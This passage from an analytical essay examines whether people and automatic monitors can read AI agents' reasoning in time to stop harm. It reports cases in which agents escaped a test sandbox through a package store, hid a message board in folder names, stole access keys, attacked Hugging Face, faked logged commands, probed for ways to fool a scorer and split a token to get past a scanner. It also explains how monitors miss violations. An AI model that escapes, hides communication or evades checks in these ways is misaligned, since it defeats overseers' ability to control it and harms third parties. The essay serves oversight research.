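A test by the UK institute gives some support to his pessimism. GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations in a simulated security setting. It missed 19 percent of the transcripts with violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame suggests that a convincing explanation can make a violation look acceptable.

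OpenAI found the opposite in 2025, when adding the reasoning nearly always helped. But the system card doesn't include the number of transcripts compared or the reason the monitor did worse. The monitor and the agent also came from the same model family and may share blind spots. The result shows that more text can make a monitor worse, but not how often it does.

OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

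If monitorability declines, fewer warnings may not mean less misconduct. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases. If the new model sets off 40 warnings, it may have misbehaved 50 times with monitors still catching 80 percent, or 100 times with monitors catching only 40 percent. To tell which happened, researchers would need cases in which they know from other evidence what the model did, as in the outcome-property tests.

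### Why monitoring is getting harder

One explanation, from Galetti (2026) in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, is the network's looped design, which earlier press reports called "recurrent depth". Galetti also speculates that OpenAI has a financial interest in not seeing what its models think. The article is an opinion column, so it is weak evidence for how a model works and weaker evidence for its maker's motives.

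OpenAI's own study of November 2026, by Pachocki and others, attributes hidden reasoning to ordinary progress in predicting text as well as to architecture. A developer can leave out a single design feature that hides reasoning, but if every improvement in the underlying model has the same effect, the only ways to avoid it are to stop improving models or to accept something like the monitorability tax.

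This can't be settled from Astra alone. A new model can differ from its predecessor in size, training and architecture at once, and any of these differences could explain a jump from 6 to 40 minutes.

The role of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is also unclear. OpenAI reported in a December 2025 paper that monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and then changed little. In OpenAI's March study, such training reduced one small open model's controllability more than tenfold, but in the November study it could increase controllability.

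These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the December paper measured what monitors could detect and the later two measured what models could control. The small model in March had also trained only on math, and training on other tasks may produce different habits. Guan and colleagues had already listed ways reward training could do harm later, even if the developer never scores the reasoning itself. For example, a length limit rewards a model for writing less. Still, OpenAI could cite reward training as a reason for confidence in 2025 but no longer could by late 2026.

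### Where monitoring still works

The UK institute still considers monitoring useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In its simulated tests, the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

OpenAI reported that Astra agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal systems. According to 凤凰网, the agents' reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering it. So although Astra had high controllability scores, it either didn't use that ability when it would have mattered or didn't use it well.

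The institute saw something similar when it tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task. Astra completed a simulated attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express reports that Astra often recognized the limits of the task in its reasoning and went past them anyway. A monitor reading that reasoning can find such statements.

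Cases like these are a biased sample, because researchers can report only the misconduct they discovered. But they show that a recent, very capable model still writes down some of what its overseers need to know.

Automatic monitors work best on long tasks, where they have more evidence, but these tasks are also the hardest for a person to monitor because there is more to read.

Follow-up questions might narrow that gap. OpenAI asked models afterward whether they had done "something sketchy" and gave the monitor their new reasoning. Monitoring improved, especially when the original reasoning had been short. The new reasoning helped more than the models' answers, so an overseer would still have to read reasoning, but it would be about whether the model had misbehaved. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they come from models older than Astra. The question also comes after the model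 has responded, too late to stop the agent with the full disk from deleting the folder.

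## Decisions carried out before anyone has read them

The fourth premise is that agents act before anyone has finished reading their reasoning, so even a reader who finds the important sentence may find it too late to act on it. How true this is depends on when the reading happens.

In review before an act, the agent waits for someone to approve its next step. In review during a run, the agent keeps working while someone follows the transcript and can stop it. Review after a run comes too late to prevent the agent's actions, but it can limit the damage, explain the cause and help settle who is responsible.

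Korbak and colleagues suggest that a monitor could block a suspicious step or replace it with a safer one. The Frontier Model Forum argues that reading the reasoning can reveal harmful intent before the model acts. Both ideas depend on the reasoning appearing before the act, but the gap may be only seconds.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time between the first sign of a harmful act and the moment when nobody can stop or undo it any more. Review can prevent the harm only if

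time to read + time to decide + time to stop < decision window

The time to read starts when the model writes the sign and ends when a reader understands it, so it includes any delay before she reaches that passage.

Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second and then immediately acts. Writing takes 200 seconds, but a person needs about 63 minutes to read the text. If she starts reading when the agent starts writing, she has read about 5 percent of the text when it acts. If the first sign of trouble appears halfway through, the agent acts 100 seconds after writing it, and she reads it about 28 minutes after that.

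Those 28 minutes may or may not matter:

| Act | When the window closes |
| --- | --- |
| Editing a file in a system that keeps old versions | When the system discards the old version, perhaps weeks later |
| Deleting a folder that has a second copy | When the second copy is gone too |
| Deleting a folder that has no second copy | When the command runs |
| Making an instant bank payment | Within seconds |
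| Publishing a password | When a stranger uses it, unless the owner changes it first |
| Sending customer records to a stranger | When the message goes out |

The agent with the full disk would type the same command in the second and third rows. The only difference is the missing copy, which the agent mentioned only in its reasoning.

An action can also become impossible to undo once other people respond to it. *Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026), mentions that Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. If officers visit someone because of a false tip, withdrawing the tip afterward doesn't undo the visit.

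There are two ways to meet the condition. Faster reading shortens the left side, and making the agent wait lengthens the right.

### Asking permission for every act

The simplest way to make an agent wait is to have it ask for permission before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default before it ran a command or changed a file. An agent that asks waits as long as the person needs, so in principle even a slow reader can read its decision before it is carried out.

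In practice, people stop reading the requests they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but plans are only loosely comparable to commands. People may reject a plan because they prefer another one, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

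An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

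The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

Asking for approval less often might bring a reviewer from 5 percent back up to the early figure of 17 percent, which is still poor.

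Many users have also stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half of command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a request. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same.

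Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users can't start a long task and walk away if they have to approve every step. Spending ten seconds on each of 300 requests takes 50 minutes, and reading 1,000 words of reasoning before each decision would take 21 hours. Most approvals therefore have to be based on the command alone, and the command to delete the folder doesn't show that the copy is missing.

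Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Given the same 1,053 dangerous commands, the program blocked 937, or 89 percent. The human testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

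Human approval can still be useful in some cases. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who lets three or four sessions run in parallel and checks in when he needs to. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. This is one customer's account, chosen by the company that sells the product, but his rule of reading a few things that affect other people and letting the rest run is sensible.

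### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without access to the internet. Their way out was Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these times, in UTC:

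| 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After agents overload Artifactory, staff discover that they have taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
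| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and shares them with other agents. |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server hands over its internal settings, including passwords. |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's private source code. |
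| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely attackers. |

OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible nine days after Hugging Face's passwords were first disclosed. But someone who read the right passage on July 8 would have had ample time to stop the agents before the attack. They had the 14 keys for about 19 hours before a Hugging Face server disclosed its passwords, and by then they had been back on the internet for more than three days.

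METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, which was far too much to read in full. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, one person reading full time would need about 36 years to finish them.

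Reading the agents' messages to each other would have been a much smaller task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the main message board and sent over a thousand messages. At ten seconds each, a person could have skimmed a thousand in under three hours, but only if they knew the board existed. The agents had hidden it in the names of folders inside Artifactory.

The reasoning also contained clear signs. According to METR, agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some refused, and War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* quotes one that called the attack "clearly infrastructure hacking", a phrase that readers need no expertise to understand.

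Still, OpenAI's staff had seen reasons to worry before July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. People investigated the June 27 alert, connected it to the right test and let the test continue. The failure was in that decision, and faster reading wouldn't have prevented it. OpenAI acknowledges that leaders responsible for its response did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the July 5 investigation.

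OpenAI has since tried to shorten that part. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, since on June 27 the test could go on without anyone showing that the activity was harmless.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen access to read 956 stored passwords and keys from one of OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests almost three hours later. If the new rule had applied and everyone had followed it, the pause would have come by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the passwords and keys.

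Stopping a model also takes time. OpenAI believed by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but it found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. A plan that relies on stopping models quickly has to include finding everything that needs to be stopped.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is far more than the hour its new rule allows, so the alert would have come early enough. The claim deserves caution because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it made the comparison, and METR did not check the claim. Staff also might not have believed the alert.

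### What reading the reasoning added afterward

Reading the transcripts later helped explain why the agents had acted. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks had looked for a way around them. OpenAI also searched old training records and found that, during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for unauthorized shortcuts and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

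A developer can act on findings like these by removing impossible tasks, no longer rewarding the shortcuts, and setting a level of misbehavior at which training has to stop.

People can read the same material and explain it differently. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the test answers online. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly about learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents could fool it. A developer worried about stolen answers would guard the answer files, while one worried about tampering would guard the scorer.

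Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an attack without any of the attacking model's reasoning to read. It reconstructed the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, with AI doing much of the reading. The company could tell what the intruder had touched and which passwords needed replacing, but not what the intruder was after or which model was behind the attack.

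The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones and the training that produced those motives. This would help prevent later incidents but would not help anyone already harmed.

A second OpenAI case involved a longer delay. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. Someone who read the agent's reasoning before it opened the files might have stopped it. By August, a reader could at best establish which files it had opened, why, and what it had done with the contents.

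### Holding only the acts that nobody can undo

If approving every action wears people out, an agent could ask for approval only before actions that nobody can reverse. It would edit files and run tests freely, and someone could read about those later. It would wait for approval before making payments, permanently deleting anything or sending messages to outsiders.

Anthropic's auto mode is a version of this in which a program makes the first decision. If the program blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user must go back to approving each action. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.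 People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Another model judged the harm. The figures are consistent with the experiment but don't prove that auto mode caused the difference.

The number of interruptions seems manageable. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10 percent of sessions have included at least one block. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 sessions a day would have to handle at least 100 blocks. At five minutes each, 100 blocks would take one employee a little over eight hours, or about a working day.

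Deciding which acts to hold is harder. A fixed list of dangerous commands isn't enough, because the danger depends on the circumstances. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The internal upload would have been routine, but publishing the report would have leaked it. A command that discards changes to a program is harmless if someone has saved them, so Anthropic's checker looks for unsaved work before allowing the command. In the case of the full disk, the checker would have to look for the second copy itself or find the agent's remark that there was no sign of one.

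A more serious objection is that harm can build up from small steps that are each allowed. An agent that needs approval only for payments over $100 could spend $29,700 without approval by making 300 payments of $99.

The Hugging Face attack grew partly through steps that were each easy to reverse. To post a message, an agent only had to create a folder in Artifactory, which any agent that could install software could do, and a folder is easy to delete. Looking up a public web page or searching a public dataset is also reversible. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions into a path that nobody sees when assessing each one separately.

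One answer is to limit totals as well as single acts, such as by capping spending at $500 a day across all of a firm's agents. This works for money, but there is no obvious way to add up a folder name, a web search and a borrowed key. For those, a better rule might be to hold an agent's first step outside its assigned area, even if someone could undo it. Anthropic's checker has a similar rule. Such a rule could have caught the attack when an agent first used a stranger's key, long before it ran a command on a server.

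OpenAI has some evidence that checks of this kind would have helped. It offers users of its coding agent a second model that reviews actions requiring special permission. The agents in ExploitGym ran without this reviewer, but in preliminary experiments on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

### Slowing agents down or pausing them

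A speed limit gives people more time without requiring anyone to decide which actions are dangerous. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second would have to slow to about five for one person to read everything. The 200-second task would then take 63 minutes, and a two-hour task would take about 38 hours. Few customers would pay for that, especially since someone would have to read the whole time.

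Limiting how often an agent acts is less restrictive than limiting how fast it thinks, because it could still think at full speed while taking only one step outside its own workspace every minute. But this limit would have achieved almost nothing in the Hugging Face intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports roughly 17,600 actions over five days, including 7,677 on Saturday, July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds. If about 700 agents shared the work, each took only about 25 actions on average, and a limit of one a minute for each agent would have allowed all of them within half an hour.

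A limit on the whole group would have mattered much more. At one action a minute across all agents, the same attack would have taken 12 days, giving Hugging Face and OpenAI more time to notice it, though someone would still have had to look. Such a limit also requires the developer to know which agents are working together, and OpenAI thought its agents were working separately.

The option to pause an AI agent doesn't slow its work until someone uses it, and then everything stops at once. The time lost depends on how many alerts are false. If nine out of ten are false and each leads to a 30-minute pause, a developer loses four and a half hours of work to false alarms for every real problem stopped. That may be acceptable during a test of dangerous abilities, but pausing an agent that keeps a hospital's computers running could itself do harm.

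Waiting for human review is also risky when an opponent can act sooner. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article about defense, argues that a human review step can be both a safeguard and a disadvantage. It cites a tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a newly published software flaw. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If attackers need only hours, a defender whose software waits overnight for permission to fix a flaw may be hacked before anyone approves the fix. The article limits this argument to certain decisions, mainly in cyber defense, and supports keeping people in charge of most others.

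This is a good reason to let a defensive program disconnect an infected computer without asking, since someone can reconnect it in the morning, but a weak reason to let an agent launch a counterattack, which is harder to undo. A developer has to consider separately whether an action must be fast and whether a mistake could be undone.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, about military targeting, reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but argues that governments should decide now which judgments remain human. Automatic air defenses already fire without a person's approval, though only within narrow limits that people set in advance. The article is also an opinion piece, and its subject is very different from office software. But setting limits in advance applies there too,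 since people can think about a limit for weeks before the agent starts, while a request during the run may get only ten seconds of attention.

Anthropic recommends that users still check Claude's actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems. This is most likely to work if requests for review are rare and include the relevant passage of reasoning, so that the reviewer sees the missing copy as well as the command. No experiment described here has tested that combination.

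### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would generally fall under it. Article 14 requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they operate. Overseers must be able to

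- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 also requires oversight to suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system works. It doesn't require anyone to read a chain of thought or approve each action. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces.

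The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit and hiring. An amending law that took effect in July postpones them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, it postpones them from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Reading a model's visible thoughts can work as oversight for a loan decision, because the employee reviewing it has plenty of time and only one applicant to think about. The bank can hold a refusal until the next day with little harm, and an employee who reverses it a week later can still repair most of the damage.

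The fit is worse for an agent that takes thousands of steps. A stop button covers only the last part of the condition, the time to stop, and it doesn't help an overseer who doesn't yet know that she should press it. Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly she must be able to notice a problem. A regulator could reasonably read "effectively" to mean before the harm occurs, but the text leaves that open. The warning about automation bias is also hard to follow, and people who approve 97 percent of requests may already know that they should look more closely.

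Even after 2027, the Act would probably not cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face. It largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test.

### Accountability after the act

Even when nobody read the reasoning in time, people may want to hold someone responsible. Winter argues that AI people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinize. Winter cites several cases from 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face and the false police tip, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

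The Hugging Face records support part of this argument. Investigators didn't need the agents' reasoning to connect the attack to OpenAI, because logs and stolen files were enough. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. A company may also have to pay for damage its software causes, whatever the software wrote beforehand.

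The reasoning matters more for the question of fault, because a court might want to know whether a developer could have foreseen what its agents would do. OpenAI's review found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during training, and that they had written explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had this evidence in its records before the attack on Hugging Face but recognized the pattern only afterward. If the agents had done the same things without writing down their reasons, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell whether the behavior was a habit the developer could have noticed or an unforeseeable accident.

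## Programs that read the reasoning on people's behalf

OpenAI looked for the pattern in its training records by reviewing millions of runs, far more than people could have read. Software has to do most of that reading, and it can start while the agents are still working.

A language model reads much faster than it writes, because it can process many tokens of existing text at once. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI eventually let METR run up to 400 million tokens a minute through its models. At that rate, reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take a little over three minutes, while one person would need about 36 years. A monitor also has to write some reasoning of its own, so real checks take longer. Still, the main obstacle to having a program read this much text is cost.

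### From transcript to alert

An automatic monitor typically works in stages. In the case of the full disk, they might look like this:

1. Software that the agent can't alter records the instruction, the reasoning, the commands and their results.
2. A cheap program screens everything. It passes over the command that lists folders and flags the one that deletes 400 gigabytes.
3. A stronger model reads the flagged command together with what came before it, and finds the remark that there is no sign of a second copy.
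4. The system allows the command, blocks it or pauses the agent.
5. If the stronger model can't settle the case, a person gets the command and the remark and decides.

The first stage is harder than it looks. METR found that in at least 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts, an agent had faked a command, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. These fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

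Using a cheap screen to choose which text a stronger model reads saves money. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this method to cut the overhead of its classifiers, which check what a model writes for policy violations, from 23 percent to about 1 percent. As a hypothetical breakdown of those totals, suppose the stronger model would add 23 percent to the computing bill if it read everything. If the screen adds 0.5 percent and passes on 2 percent of the text, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or about 1 percent.

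The drawback is that the stronger model never checks any transcript the screen clears. If each stage catches 90 percent of the bad transcripts it receives, the two together catch 81 percent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a version that uses more computing power. Its first stage reads the model's internal activity at every token, as a probe does. Anything suspicious goes to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work, though the figure varies a lot by type of work.

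Even 20 percent is far less than a human reader would cost. For GPT-6 Astra's average test task, 20 percent of the price is about 65 cents, compared with about $43 for a person to read the reasoning. Customer prices differ from computing costs, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

### Checking before the act or afterward

Like a person, a monitor can read the agent's reasoning before an act, during a run or after it. Reading before an act makes the agent wait, while reading later increases the damage it could do before anyone responds.

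| When the monitor reads | Cost to the agent | What a caught agent may already have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before each risky act | A wait every time | Nothing harmful, if the monitor recognizes the first bad act |
| During the run | Little, until the monitor pauses it | Whatever it did between the first sign and the pause |
| After the run | None | Everything in the run, plus whatever follows from it |

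If a check takes two seconds and an agent runs 300 commands, checking every command before it runs adds ten minutes. This delay is tolerable on a task that takes hours but irritating on one that takes five minutes.

Checking afterward avoids the wait. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, a Help Net Security report on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as monitoring their internal coding agents this way. At OpenAI, the review arrives about 30 minutes after the session. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents took about 160 actions every 30 minutes. The warning can also arrive after a colleague has merged the agent's code into the company's software. The company can usually remove merged code, so the delay is acceptable for many coding mistakes, but not for a leaked password.

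Checking single actions in advance has a different weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for very long periods, that tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the command. A monitor that looked at one command at a time could have missed this, but one that read the reasoning could easily have caught it, because the model wrote there that it was getting around the scanner.

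OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

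That judgment is a little generous. In one of the misses, the model ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine, which did no harm because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI also gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the monitor misses something.

A monitor that follows a run step by step may have to read the same text many times. If a run has 300 steps of 500 words each, reading it once at the end means reading 150,000 words. A monitor that starts again from the beginning at every step reads about 22.6 million words, unless it can store and reuse its earlier work.

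False alarms accumulate too. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless steps, a run of 300 harmless steps has a 95 percent chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 0.1 percent, the chance is still 26 percent. OpenAI says it made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

### How well monitors find errors that nobody planted

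In OpenAI's 2025 tests, monitors did much better when given a model's reasoning than when given only its actions and answers. Those tests used situations designed to bring out misconduct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) instead tested monitors on mistakes that models made unprompted.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions, 237 in all. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way.

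Eight models, one of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro again, then read the solutions and reported whether each contained an error and where the first one was. These are the results for five of them:

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Error-free solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 64.4% |
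| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 52.5% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of error-free solutions passed, so random guessing scores 50 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the most errors, but only because it flagged nearly every solution. The eight models had a mean balanced accuracy of 63.7 percent, and on average they identified the faulty step in only 26.1 percent of the flawed solutions.

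Monitors did much better when the researchers also gave them the correct answer, with an average balanced accuracy of 79.6 percent. But a rule that ignores the reasoning and compares the model's answer with the correct one would have scored 88.8 percent. The monitors seem to have used the correct answer in much the same way. Their catch rate rose by 29.9 percentage points for errors that led to wrong answers. It fell by 8.3 points for flawed solutions with a right answer, though that drop could be due to chance.

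To confirm this, Yeadon and colleagues left the wrong solutions unchanged but told the monitors that the solutions' answers were correct. The monitors flagged the solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had located the first error exactly. When told the wrong answer was correct, monitors accepted the solution as sound in 98 of those cases.

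Conversely, when the researchers gave monitors a false answer alongside an error-free solution, flagging rose by 58 points. Most of the new flags marked a step in the middle of the argument as wrong, so the monitors were reporting nonexistent errors that fit the false answer.

An agent may also reach an acceptable result by cheating. If its code passes every test because it tampered with the tests, a monitor that gives weight to the passing tests may judge its reasoning too leniently. Similarly, when an agent attaches its own account of what it did, human reviewers tend to go along with its stated intentions, according to Help Net Security.

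The physics results probably make monitors look worse than they would in most oversight work. Only two of the 24 right answers rested on a failed argument. In one, a model was asked whether adding a mute raises or lowers a certain frequency of a violin. Its reasoning was that the amplitude goes down, so it answered "down", which was also correct for the frequency. Most of the other errors were side remarks, slips that didn't affect the answer, or mistakes the model corrected, and an overseer loses little if a monitor misses those. Recognizing a plain statement of intent such as "Let's hack" also requires no advanced physics.

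However, none of the solutions was written to fool anyone. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which training a model against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded the monitor.

The team also tried showing the monitors one step at a time with later steps hidden, which is closer to checking an agent before it acts. Average balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 61.4 percent, and the monitors identified the right step even less often. Fable 5 still accepted 96.7 percent of the error-free solutions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted only 17.8 percent. The test changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from hiding the later steps.

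### Nine real cases among a thousand alerts

An accurate monitor can still raise far more false alarms than true ones if misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week, of which 10 are bad, and its monitor flags 90 percent of the bad transcripts and 1 percent of the good ones. The monitor raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (99,990 × 0.01). Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, or a working week for two people.

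Employing two reviewers is affordable, but a person can read only about 1,200 words in five minutes, so the reviewer has to rely on an excerpt that the monitor picked. Reading all 1,009 transcripts in full would take about 1,430 hours, or a working week for 36 people, if each were 20,000 words long, the average for an Astra task.

A false alarm rate of 1 percent is also optimistic if the monitor has to judge difficult work. With Fable 5's rates from the physics test, the company would catch 7 of the 10 bad transcripts and get 3,900 false alerts, which would take 325 hours to review. With DeepSeek V4 Flash's rates, review would take about 7,700 hours. A developer can reduce the number of false alerts by setting the monitor to raise an alert only at high confidence, but it will then miss more bad transcripts.

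A better remedy is a second monitor that rereads whatever the first one flags. The table assumes that it has the same error rates as the first:

| Who has to flag a transcript | Bad ones flagged, out of 10 | False alerts | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| Both, with independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 1.5 hours |
| Both, where the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 17 hours |
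| Both, with identical errors | 9 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| Either one, with independent errors | 9.9 | 1,990 | 167 hours |

If the errors are independent, the company gives up about one real case a week and saves more than 82 hours. If a missed case could be disastrous, it may prefer the option in the last row and pay for the extra reviewers.

But two monitors rarely make independent errors. Any model may wrongly flag a transcript of a legitimate security test because it is full of talk about attacks, and any model may accept a plausible excuse. In the physics experiment, a false answer pushed all seven monitors tested in the same direction, although they came from six developers. The second monitor is more likely to make different mistakes if it looks at different evidence, such as the agent's commands without its explanation of them.

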